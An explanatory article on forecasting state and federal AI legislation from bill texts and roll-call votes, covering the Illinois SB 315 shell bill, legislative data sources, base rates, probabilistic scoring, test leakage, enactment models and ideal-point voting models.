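# Forecasting AI regulation from bill texts and legislative votes

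## Bills, votes and what a forecast is

Legislative forecasting uses a legislature's public record to estimate which rules it will adopt and in what words. The record consists of bill texts, sponsors' names, amendments and votes, and most of it is free to download. Political scientists use this record to study how legislators behave and how laws spread. Companies, officials and campaigners might use the same methods to see which rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are coming. In the United States, most of the activity is in the states. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted roughly 100 new laws, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026).

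### One bill, from filing to signature

Bills follow much the same route in every state. A member files the bill, the chamber's leaders send it to a committee, the committee votes on whether to recommend it, and the full chamber amends it and votes. The second chamber then repeats these steps (Nebraska has only one chamber), and both must agree on a single text before it goes to the governor. A bill is usually enacted, or becomes law, when the governor signs it, though a legislature can also override a veto.

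Illinois Senate Bill 315 is a useful example because it produced data at every step, and some of that data would have misled anyone following it. The bill is now the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which places duties on frontier developers, defined as companies that train AI models above a compute threshold, here 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025), the text as Senator Don Harmon introduced it, contains none of this. It amends the sentence that gives a predatory-lending law its short title, and almost the only visible change in the printed version is that the word "the" appears twice.

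SB 315 was a shell bill, a placeholder that leaders file before the deadline so that members can fill it in later. The Caucus Blog (2025), which sides with House Republicans and criticizes the practice, counted more than 1,300 shell bills that year and explains that the label "TECH" marks them. SB 315 was titled "BUSINESS-TECH". The Senate's Executive Committee approved the empty bill 11–0 in March 2025, and in April the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee, where it stayed for over a year.

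Senator Mary Edly-Allen first filed the AI text in February 2026 as a separate bill, SB3312 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026), which gathered co-sponsors but never came out of committee. On 11 May she filed an amendment to the old shell instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* replaces "everything after the enacting clause" with the AI act. Using a shell is faster because Illinois requires three readings on three different days in each chamber, and a shell has already had some of them. The last House vote came 16 days after she filed the amendment.

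| Step | What happened to SB 315 | What it left in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 24 January 2025, Harmon | Number, title, sponsor, first text |
| Committee | 11–0 on the shell; 13–0 on the first AI amendment; 12–0 in the House | Committee names, tallies, deadlines |
| Amendment | Four Senate floor amendments, all adopted 21 May 2026 | A dated text for each change |
| Floor votes | Senate 52–5 on 21 May; House 110–0 on 27 May | Roll calls |
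| Governor | Signature on 6 July 2026 | Date of enactment, Public Act 104-0538 |

The dates and tallies up to the final House vote come from *IL SB0315*, the bill's page on LegiScan, a commercial tracking service. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports the signature. A roll call is a vote in which the clerk records each member's yes or no by name. Researchers use roll calls to place legislators on a scale, but unanimous ones are of little use for that. The House split 66 to 29 over suspending one of its own rules two days before its 110–0 vote, but that earlier vote was procedural.

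### Where the data are

LegiScan covers every bill in the fifty states and Congress, with an archive back to 2010. Its *Legislative Data Export* splits a session into six files: bills, dated history, sponsors, people, roll calls, and individual votes. In the votes file, 1 means yea, 2 nay, 3 an abstention and 4 an absence. Joining the files on their identifiers expands a vote total such as 52–5 into a row for each senator.

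Open States, which now belongs to the company Plural, uses automated programs to copy similar material from state legislatures' websites. Open States' *Bulk Data* offers it by session. According to Plural's *Tools and API*, the material includes every version of each bill, which is important for a bill like SB 315. Congress.gov, the official source for Congress, now has searchable House roll calls from 2023 onward, with each member's vote (Library of Congress, 2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association that serves the legislatures, keeps lists of AI bills and their status.

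These sources have gaps. Plural Policy's *Open Legislative Data Report Card Methodology* (2024) marks down five states (Hawaii, Indiana, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Texas) for publishing no stand-alone roll calls. States also use different terms for the stages of a bill. The University of Denver's data centre, CAID, ran into this problem when it built its *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* from 1.4 million Plural bills, and it falls back on NCSL's status field. The same entry can also precede different outcomes. "Rule 3-9(a) / Re-referred to Assignments" appears in the history of both Illinois bills, but SB 3312 apparently went no further, while SB 315 later became law.

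Deciding which bills count as AI bills also takes judgment. CAID searches bill titles and texts for about 128 keyword patterns. Another 36, including "token" and "temperature", were dropped after a manual check of about 650 bills. A search like this in 2025 would have missed SB 315, which contained nothing about AI at the time.

### Five questions that people run together

Someone who asks "is this regulation coming?" may want any of five answers.

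Bill introductions are often easy to foresee. Texas lawmakers had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November 2026 for a session that opens in January 2027, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*, a newsletter from a firm that tracks state legislation.

Whether a forecast turns out to be correct can depend on whether it concerns a numbered bill or the legislation itself. "Will SB 3312 become law?" looks set to resolve as no, but "Will Illinois enact the AI Safety Measures Act in 2026?" resolved as yes. A model that scores bills by number would count a prediction that SB 3312 fails as correct and miss that Illinois enacted the act.

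A provision is one operative rule inside a bill, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. After one government adopts a provision, a forecaster can estimate whether others will adopt it too. Illinois modelled its law on ones that California and New York signed in late 2025, so a forecaster could treat those two states' adoption as evidence about Illinois. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the effect of one government's adoption on another's.

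Forecasters may need to predict a bill's final wording as well as whether it will pass. The official synopsis of SB 3312 includes a public computing consortium called ILCompute and doesn't mention outside audits. LegiScan's summary of the final SB 315 includes annual third-party audits but not ILCompute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audits first among the differences from the California and New York laws. A forecaster reading the February synopsis could therefore have predicted enactment correctly but missed the audit requirement, the provision that compliance departments now care about most.

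A forecast can cover whether a law will last after it is enacted. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024, but it had not taken effect by March 2026, and lawmakers rewrote it that spring. The Colorado Senate passed the rewrite 34–1. MultiState reported in July 2026 that federal courts had blocked California and Hawaii statutes on AI-generated election content.

The chance that a rule becomes law and stays in force is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, an 80% chance that someone introduces a certain rule, a 12% chance that the bill passes if introduced, a 50% chance that the rule survives amendment if the bill passes, and a 90% chance that a surviving rule is still in force two years later. The chance that the rule is in force at that point is 0.8 × 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 4%. A published accuracy figure almost always covers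 only one step, and good evidence on that step can't replace evidence on the others.

### How to score a probability

If 10 of 100 bills pass, a forecaster who says "no" to every bill is right 90 times but gives no information about which bills will pass. The pass rate for state AI bills in 2025 was close to this, with legislatures enacting 136 of 1,136, according to a MultiState count that the Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites.

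In this field, always guessing the more common outcome can often give high accuracy. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) tested models of which state bills reach the floor, and guessing each state's more common outcome was already right 68% of the time on average. Its tables therefore give a probabilistic loss alongside accuracy.

Two such penalties are standard, and lower is better for both. In both, p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is the outcome, 1 if the bill passed and 0 if it did not.

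- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)².
- Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened).

Under both the Brier score and log loss, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at p = q. Log loss penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily.

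Here are five ways to forecast the 100 bills. The last two forecasters pick the same 20 bills as promising, and 8 of them pass. The ranking column gives the chance that a randomly chosen bill that passed received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that failed, with ties counting as half.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every bill | 90% | 0.100 | infinite | 0.50 |
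| 1% for every bill | 90% | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.50 |
| 10% for every bill | 90% | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| 40% for the 20 bills, 2.5% for the rest | 90% | 0.068 | 0.228 | 0.83 |
| 80% for the 20 bills, 20% for the rest | 86% | 0.124 | 0.417 | 0.83 |

The first four rows have the same accuracy because none of them ever goes above 50%. The flat "no" has infinite log loss because it gave zero probability to ten things that happened. The Brier score penalizes such errors less, so the flat "no" scores only slightly worse than the third row.

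The third row, a constant forecast of the base rate, is the one to beat. The base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened, so using it takes no knowledge of any particular bill. In practice it has to come from earlier sessions, so it will be a little off. The fourth forecaster improves on the constant's Brier score by about a quarter. The fifth ranks the bills exactly as the fourth does but gives them poorly calibrated probabilities, and it does worse than the constant on both scores. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) warns that a language model forecasting clinical trials, about three in four of which finish, can rank them well and still do worse than a constant forecast.

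The past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable are called the reference class. The choice is difficult because a bill can belong to several classes at once, each with its own base rate. SB 315 was an Illinois bill, a shell bill, an AI bill and a bill that a committee had approved unanimously. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) reports a base rate of about 4% for all bills in Congress.

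### Testing on cases the model has not seen

A model can fit past data perfectly and still be useless for forecasting. For example, a list of the ten bill numbers that passed last session would make no errors on that session's bills but couldn't predict which bills will pass in the next. Real models have a milder form of this problem when they have many variables and few enactments to learn from, because they pick up coincidences. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which checks the model on cases that weren't used to fit it. For legislation, the test cases should also be later than those used for fitting. A random split can put near-copies of the same bill in both the fitting and test data, as with the two Illinois bills.

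A test set from a later period than the training data can still be unfair if its inputs contain traces of the outcome. In Congress, 87% of bill texts never change after introduction because the bills go no further, so a second version is a strong hint that a bill advanced. A fair test of a January 2025 forecast for SB 315 has to use the lending-law text, because the latest version is the AI act. Sponsor data can leak too. LegiScan records Edly-Allen becoming chief sponsor on 12 May 2026, which fits the bill's history, but also on 23 January 2025, the day before Harmon filed it. A model trained on the earlier entry could learn an association that no forecaster had at the time.

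Language models add another way for the result to leak into a test, because it may be in their training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question on whether a country will enter recession by the end of 2023. A model may recall the answer if it was known before the training data ended, but otherwise has to reason. Sorting the cases by date solves this only if the date is the right one. In the clinical-trial study, a check based on when results were posted appeared to rule out memorisation, but every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before Claude's training cutoff, and all but one before GPT-5.5's. The same mistake is easy to make with bills. SB 315 was virtually settled by the end of May, so a test that dates it by the July signature would wrongly give credit for forecasting it in June.

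The choice of questions can also give answers away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test set limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024, one of which asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was yes. A legislative equivalent would be to ask, as if from January 2025, whether SB 315 will require outside audits. SB 315 was a lending bill then, so nobody would have thought to ask this without knowing how the bill later changed. The paper's preferred test is to collect predictions about future events and score them as the events resolve.

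### The argument for forecasting from the record

The case for using this material to anticipate AI rules depends on three claims. One is that the record contains signals of coming rules. The Illinois example supports this claim because the February filing of SB 3312 was public, as were the California and New York laws.

The signals must also come early enough to be useful, and the Illinois evidence is more mixed on this. Anyone following SB 3312 had five months' notice before the signature. Someone watching only SB 315 had 16 days between the first AI amendment and the final House vote, and even a confident forecast with a good score at that point would have left a company little time to prepare or object.

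A forecast also assumes that whatever produced the past patterns will continue to operate. Elections are the most obvious threat to this assumption. In November 2026 more than 500 state legislative seats changed hands, and Democrats won the Texas House for the first time since 2002, according to MultiState. A model fitted to two decades of Texas roll calls under Republican control may pass every out-of-sample test that those decades allow, but its data would include no votes from a Democratic-controlled House like the one that meets in January.

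## The chance that a bill becomes law

A forecaster who knows nothing else about a bill can start from the base rate, the share of similar bills that become law. For state AI bills, published figures range from about 9% to nearly 40%, depending mostly on which bills the researchers counted and when they stopped counting.

### Which bills count

*Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) built one of the largest collections by searching about 1.45 million state bills with a two-tier keyword system, which was checked against the National Conference of State Legislatures' database. The search kept 3,124 bills. A language model then sorted them by purpose, and people validated the results. Regulatory bills made up 61.7%. One in four bills was purely procedural, calling for a task force, study or report without creating substantive policy.

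The other collection, from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, holds 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025 (ACLU, 2026). In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) selected the bills using a curated list of terms because they wanted to compare the bills' wording. The collection can't show how many of its latest bills passed, because it stops in April, when many legislatures were still in session.

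The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organization, tracked a much narrower set of bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers 210 bills in 42 states that could affect companies building or using AI. It leaves out bills that mention AI in passing, updates to criminal law, and most bills on elections, housing and schools. It includes bills on government use of AI if they would bind private vendors.

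Gluck and colleagues put the share enacted at about 9%. Their supplement lists 20 laws, but only 11 had a governor's signature at the time. The other nine had passed both chambers. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one of those nine, California's AB 1064, as vetoed. The supplement's list also leaves out laws that concern only government use, although such bills are among the 210 tracked. Elsewhere, the supplement reports that Republicans sponsored 40.5% of all the tracked bills that passed. That percentage is possible only if at least 37 bills passed, which is about 18% of the 210.

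*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) uses a tracker kept by the Brookings Institution, the think tank that employs the researchers. The tracker held 386 bills from all 50 states on 20 October 2025, and the paper groups some 20 categories of bill into three themes. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", 44 (39%) had passed. Denford and colleagues suspect that these are mostly proposals to build institutions, which few legislators oppose. The pass rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and lower still for bills protecting individuals.

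Three other counts help with comparison. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers every bill related to AI. The University of Denver's CAID tracker separates "core" bills, which are mainly about AI, from "adjacent" bills, which mention it as a tool, and CAID (2026) gives the totals for Colorado. For Congress, *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) scanned 82,967 bills from 2015 onward for titles about AI.

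| Count | Bills | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langehennig and Roney, state AI bills | 3,124 | sorted by purpose | – |
| ACLU and Brown, state and federal | 1,804 | compared by wording | – |
| MultiState, all states, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState, all states, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| Gluck and colleagues, laws that bind industry | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Gluck and colleagues, all laws | 210 | at least 37 | at least 18% |
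| Denford and colleagues, governance theme | 114 | 44 | 38.6% |
| CAID, core AI bills in Colorado | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Le and colleagues, Congress | 558 | 14 | 2.5% |

AI bills seem to pass less often than bills in general. *How Predictable is Your State?* puts the average passage rate for state bills on all subjects at over 30%, though the rate varies a lot between states. Washington State passed about 18% of this year's bills, according to *Legislatures Tackling Taxes and Data Centers* (Hebert, 2026).

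A narrow reference class is usually more useful to a forecaster. Someone asking whether a state will impose a binding duty on AI companies should not use the governance theme's 38.6%, or a count that includes study commissions. The state also matters. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* reports that, in the five most common AI topics of 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter.

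### Bills that are still pending

The 15.5% enactment rate for transparency bills is also provisional. When Denford and colleagues counted the bills, 80% were still active and fewer than 5% had failed. Statisticians call such data right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before every outcome was known. Counting the pending bills as failures gives 15.5%, while excluding them gives 15.5 ÷ 20, or 77.5%. The final rate could in principle fall anywhere between 15.5% and 95.5%.

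Le and colleagues audited 1,233 AI policy documents, mostly American, and found 428 recorded as in force, 792 as pending and only 13 as dead. The share that eventually takes effect could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 99%, depending on what happens to the pending documents. It is almost certainly near the bottom of that range, because a bill that passes gets a date and a signature, while one that fails often just sits in committee and is still recorded as pending. The usual statistical corrections for censoring would badly inflate the forecast here, because they assume that pending cases will turn out roughly like the settled ones.

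Some pending bills can no longer pass because of session rules. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026. Bills from 2025 could carry over in 23 of them. In the other 21, bills that hadn't passed by the end of 2025 were dead. To illustrate with invented numbers, if half of the 80 pending bills in every 100 were in states without carry-over, and one in 20 of the rest passed, two more would become law and the final rate would be 17.5%.

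The date of the count can matter as much as the definition. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same Brookings tracker had 22 laws among 260 bills, or 8.5%, in June 2025. By October the governance theme alone had twice that many laws, partly because the tracker had added 126 bills since June.

The 2026 sessions raise the same difficulty because the year's final total isn't in yet. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by August. The fullest national count of enacted laws is in Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), which reported 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of 2025. California's main batch came later. On 15 September, Tobey, Carr and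 Atleson wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that the governor had signed several bills and had yet to act on the rest.

By 1 July 2025, states had enacted 76% of that year's eventual AI laws. If the same share holds in 2026, the year will end with about 143 laws, a little under 10% of Engine's 1,500 bills. This estimate is rough because the laws and bills come from different trackers, but the same trackers give 13% for 2025 (159 laws and 1,208 bills). The rate in MultiState's own series also fell, from 15.6% to 11.9%. Because a smaller share of AI bills is becoming law, last year's rate is probably too high for next year's bills.

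### How an enactment model works

An enactment model estimates a probability for each bill instead of applying one base rate to all of them. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, John Nay's study of Congress, covers 68,863 bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 became law.

Nay trained one language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed, separately for each chamber, and used both to score every sentence of a new bill. Let π be the share of that chamber's earlier bills that became law, and let E and F be the probabilities of a sentence under the enacted-bill and failed-bill models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sentence comes from a bill that becomes law is πE / (πE + (1 − π)F). If π is 4% and the sentence is ten times as likely under the enacted-bill model, the result is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.96), or 29%. The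 bill's text score is the average over its sentences.

The next step adds context, such as the sponsor's party, years in Congress and position on the committee, the number of cosponsors, the subject and the month. Three statistical models learn from the context and the text score together. A regression then learns how much weight to give each model.

Nay tested the result by predicting each Congress with models trained only on earlier Congresses. The table uses the penalties and ranking measure introduced earlier.

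| Forecast | Ranking | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's past base rate | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| At introduction, text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| At introduction, context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
| At introduction, both | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
| Latest version, text only | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| Latest version, context only | 0.87 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| Latest version, both | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

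At introduction, the text alone ranks bills fairly well by their chance of becoming law, but the probabilities it gives are hardly better than the base rate. Who sponsored the bill matters more than what it would do. The latest version of the text is far more informative, partly because having a second version is itself a sign that the bill has advanced. For example, Nay found that longer bills were less likely to become law when he used the original texts, but more likely when he used the latest ones.

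An early score can miss what a bill will become. The Affordable Care Act began as H.R. 3590, a short bill on housing tax changes for service members, and ended as a 906-page health insurance law. The model gave it a 23% chance based on the original text and 60% based on the latest, against a base rate of 5%. The 23% was a good forecast of whether H.R. 3590 would become law, but not of whether Congress would overhaul health insurance. The model did better on other bills that named the Act. None of the 296 others with its name in their titles became law, and the model scored 96% of the bills to repeal or amend the Act below the base rate.

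### The same exercise in the states

*How Predictable is Your State?*, by Vlad Eidelman and colleagues at the tracking company FiscalNote, extends the approach to all 50 states and over a million bills. It predicts whether a bill reaches the floor, which is easier than becoming law. On average 41% of bills reach the floor, but the share is under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Because legislatures differ this much, the paper uses a separate model for each chamber.

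Always guessing the more common outcome gave 68% accuracy and a log loss of 0.60. Using only the short official title and description raised accuracy to 73%, and using only sponsor information raised it to 76%. Committee and other bill information, without sponsor identities or text, reached 81%. All the context together reached 84.6%, and adding the text raised this to 85.9%, with a log loss of 0.31. The total gain over guessing is about 18 percentage points, of which the text adds 1.3 when the model already includes sponsor and committee information.

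The useful predictors vary by state, so it is risky to use a model built for one legislature in another. Having a sponsor in the majority party was the most important sponsor feature in Wisconsin and among the least important in Texas, where parties were weaker.

The test was also easier than Nay's. Eidelman and colleagues split the bills into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, so later sessions could help predict earlier ones. A bill reintroduced every year could also appear in nearly identical form in both the training and test data. Their features include the current status of a companion bill in the other chamber, which a forecaster may not know on the first day. Accuracy would probably be lower on a future session.

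### Language models as forecasters

Newer studies use large language models, though not always to forecast. In *LegiGPT*, Yun and Lee (2025) used one to identify transport bills in South Korea's National Assembly, then used other methods to find what shaped the bills' outcomes. The number and balance of conservative and progressive sponsors mattered most, along with the size of the district and its electorate.

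Le and colleagues tested forecasting methods on 99 AI bills with known outcomes, 38 of them adopted. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly, so blind guessing scores 0.50. A language model given each bill's summary and provisions scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was federal scored 0.86, because Congress rarely passes AI bills.

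Adding a list of earlier events raised the score to 0.89, and a version with eight cooperating agents reached 0.96. Neither result is reliable. Of the 289 events that the researchers could verify, 229 came from analyses published after the bill's date, and an analyst who knows that a bill passed will tend to pick out the events that led to it. The agents ran on models trained after 64% of the bills, so the outcomes may have been in their training data. The sample is also unusual, since 38% of its bills passed, and balanced accuracy doesn't measure whether bills given a 20% chance pass one time in five. So far, no test free of these problems has shown that language models predict better than the older approach, which uses sponsors, committees and past rates.

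### What helps an AI bill pass

Two studies look at AI bills specifically. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 dissertation, covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025 and also compares their wording. It uses logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a bill multiplies its odds of becoming law. In a made-up example, an aligned sponsor who doubled the odds would raise a bill's chance from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 18% (odds of 2 to 9).

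Kim found that bills were significantly more likely to pass when the sponsor was aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills were also more likely to pass when they had more cosponsors, and in states with more technology jobs or greater institutional capacity. They were less likely to pass in states with a higher Republican share of the presidential vote, a larger economy or a more educated population.

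Alignment is a better predictor than party for future bills. In the Future of Privacy Forum's data, bills sponsored by Republicans passed about twice as often as those sponsored by Democrats, but part of that gap probably reflects which party controlled the states in question. Alignment changes when control of a chamber does, as it did in the Texas House after November's election, where a fixed bonus for Republican sponsors would now be wrong. The cosponsor result needs more caution because bills gain cosponsors as they advance, so a final count partly measures the success it is supposed to predict. In Nay's data, the median bill had two cosponsors at introduction and six in the latest record.

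Denford and colleagues compared states instead of individual bills. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. The six conditions were income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and the state's partisan lean. Failure to pass AI bills was most clearly associated with a weak business environment, followed by a low-skilled workforce. AI bills also tended to stall in rich Democratic-leaning states and in Republican-leaning states with a Democratic governor.

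These patterns are weak grounds for a forecast. Even if each condition were a yes or no, six of them would give 64 possible combinations, more than there are states, so some combination was likely to fit by chance. "Not passed" also includes both failed and pending bills, which brings back the censoring problem. State-level patterns also can't distinguish between two bills in the same legislature. Both studies find that richer states have more trouble passing AI bills, but the findings on education are less clear, since the Brookings study links both high and low skills to trouble of some kind.

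Both studies explain past outcomes, and neither is presented as a test on new bills. Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis once the 2026 sessions end. A harder test would be to use the 2025 patterns, unchanged, to assign probabilities to the 2026 bills and check whether those probabilities are more accurate than a simple base rate.

### Whether forecasts come too late

These models become more accurate as a bill nears passage, but by then lobbyists have finished and companies have little time left to prepare. The two large studies give a rough measure of how much of the improvement is available at introduction. In Nay's study of Congress, the best model cut log loss by 0.035 at introduction and by 0.074 with the latest version of the bill, so a little under half of the improvement was available on the first day. In the study of state floor action, about two-thirds of the total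 reduction in log loss was available at introduction. Adding later events such as votes and amendments then halved the log loss to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 86% to 94%.

Suppose that 150 of 1,500 AI bills will become law, and that the scores of passing and failing bills follow bell curves of equal width. With Nay's introduction-day ranking of 0.85, a company that read only the 300 top-scoring bills would find about 100 of the 150 future laws. With the later ranking of 0.96, it would find about 135. The early model is good enough for deciding what to read, but much less useful for deciding what to spend money on, since about two in three of its top 300 bills would fail.

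Even that assumes the set of bills includes the relevant ones, and a shell bill like SB 315 would not have been in the set on the day it was introduced.

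## Ideal points: what past votes say about future ones

An ideal-point model predicts how each legislator will vote on a bill, whereas an enactment model predicts what happens to the bill as a whole. Adding up the individual predictions gives a forecast of the tally. Political scientists have used ideal-point models on Congress for decades, and the basic version needs only the record of who voted yes or no.

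### The spatial model

The spatial model of voting treats policies as points on a line, usually running from liberal to conservative. Each legislator has a favorite point, called the ideal point, and likes a policy less the further it is from there. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a legislator who wants to spend $300 billion on defense and would be less happy with $250 billion, and less happy still with $200 billion. A vote is a choice between the policy that applies if the bill passes and the policy that applies if it fails, which is often current law. Legislators tend to vote for whichever is nearer their ideal point.

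Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, turn this into a probability. Let x be the legislator's ideal point, Y the outcome if the bill passes and N the outcome if it fails. The value of each outcome to the legislator is minus the squared distance to it, plus a random term for everything the line leaves out, such as a favor owed or a mistake. Subtracting the value of N from the value of Y cancels the x² terms and leaves 2(Y − N)x − (Y² − N²), plus the random part. The probability that legislator i votes yes on bill j is therefore

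P(yes) = F(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ)

- xᵢ is the legislator's ideal point.
- βⱼ, the bill's discrimination, is 2(Y − N). It measures how strongly the bill separates one end of the line from the other. It is negative if the bill moves policy to the left, and near zero if a legislator's position makes no difference to the vote.
- αⱼ, the bill's difficulty, is Y² − N². The higher it is, the fewer legislators vote yes.
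- F converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logistic version, F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), is the easiest to work with by hand.

Clinton and colleagues also divide β and α by the size of the random term, which is 1 in this example. Some papers add α instead of subtracting it, so in their results a high "difficulty" means a bill passes easily.

An invented chamber has a liberal at −1, a moderate at 0 and a conservative at +1. Current law sits at 0.5, and a strict AI bill sits at −1. Then β = 2(−1 − 0.5) = −3 and α = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For the liberal, βx − α = 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, and F(2.25) is 0.90. If an amendment weakens the bill to −0.5, β becomes −2 and α becomes 0.

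| Legislator | Ideal point | Yes on the strict bill | Yes on the amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Conservative | +1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chance of at least two yes votes | | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The amendment barely lowers the liberal's probability of voting yes and raises the bill's chance of passing from 31% to 50%. The bottom row assumes that the three legislators vote independently. If party leaders press their members, several votes change together, and the individual probabilities are no longer enough to calculate the chance of passage.

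### Where the scores come from

Researchers can't observe x, β or α, so they estimate all three together from the votes. For the House of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues had 440 members and 1,073 roll calls that weren't unanimous. They therefore had to estimate the one-line model's 2,586 unknowns (440 ideal points, 1,073 discriminations and 1,073 difficulties) from 444,326 individual votes.

The best-known scores are NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal invented. It usually has two dimensions and finds the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. It models a legislator's preferences with a bell-shaped curve, whereas Clinton and colleagues use squared distance. Voteview's *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (2026) updates the scores as Congress votes.

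Clinton and colleagues use a Bayesian method that starts from vague assumptions about every unknown. It simulates the range of values that fit the votes, which gives each ideal point a margin of error. On the 1999–2000 House, their scores and NOMINATE's correlate at 0.996, so the choice between them rarely matters for a large chamber with many votes, though it matters more in a small chamber or for a member with few votes. More recent work on margins of error includes *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma identity* (2026), which fits the logistic version of the same model.

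Votes alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing two senators' scores, Kennedy at −1 and Helms at +1, or giving the whole chamber a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If a forecaster does this separately for each state, a score of 0.5 in Texas and 0.5 in Vermont can describe very different politicians. The Shor–McCarty scores put state legislators on a common scale with the help of a questionnaire that candidates in many states answered. They run from roughly −3 for the most liberal legislators to 3 for the most conservative. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses these scores to study votes on AI bills.

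### Not a party label, and not an opinion

An ideal point summarizes how someone votes. It usually separates the parties, but it differs from party membership. In May 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Clinton and colleagues estimated every senator's position before and after the switch and found that Jeffords moved left. But they estimated a 7% chance that he had moved furthest, compared with 28% for Paul Wellstone, who had been a Democrat throughout. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader, went from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st.

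Daschle's move probably reflected his new job more than a change of mind. Party pressure can distort scores in a similar way. If leaders persuade reluctant members to vote the party line, the model attributes those votes to the members' own positions. The parties then look further apart than their members really are.

The score doesn't include a legislator's stated opinions. If a state senator gives speeches about the dangers of AI but has never voted on an AI bill, her score reflects only her votes on taxes, schools and other issues. Using that score to predict her vote on an AI bill assumes that AI divides legislators the same way those issues do.

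A single left–right score fits some legislators and subjects less well than others. *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (Gerrish and Blei, 2011) includes 761 votes by Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican. Its model matched 84% of them, against an average of 96% per legislator. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee et al., 2025) places members and bills of the 2023–2024 Congress on a two-dimensional map. Bills on surveillance and privacy are among those that depart from the usual party positions. AI rules overlap with both subjects, so a single score may miss part of what drives votes on them.

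### A bill nobody has voted on

The one-dimensional model of Clinton and colleagues correctly classified 89.9% of House votes, but this isn't a forecast, because the same votes were used to estimate each bill's β and α. A new bill has no votes from which to estimate them, so even a forecaster who knows every legislator's ideal point exactly must guess β and α from something else, such as the bill's text or its sponsor, before using the formula.

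Gerrish and Blei described their study as the first to test such guesses on new bills. They estimated ideal points and bill parameters from past votes, then fitted a model that predicts a bill's β and α from its wording. One version uses counts of phrases, and another first sorts the words into 64 topics. For a new bill, the formula combines the predicted β and α with each member's ideal point to give the probability that the member votes yes.

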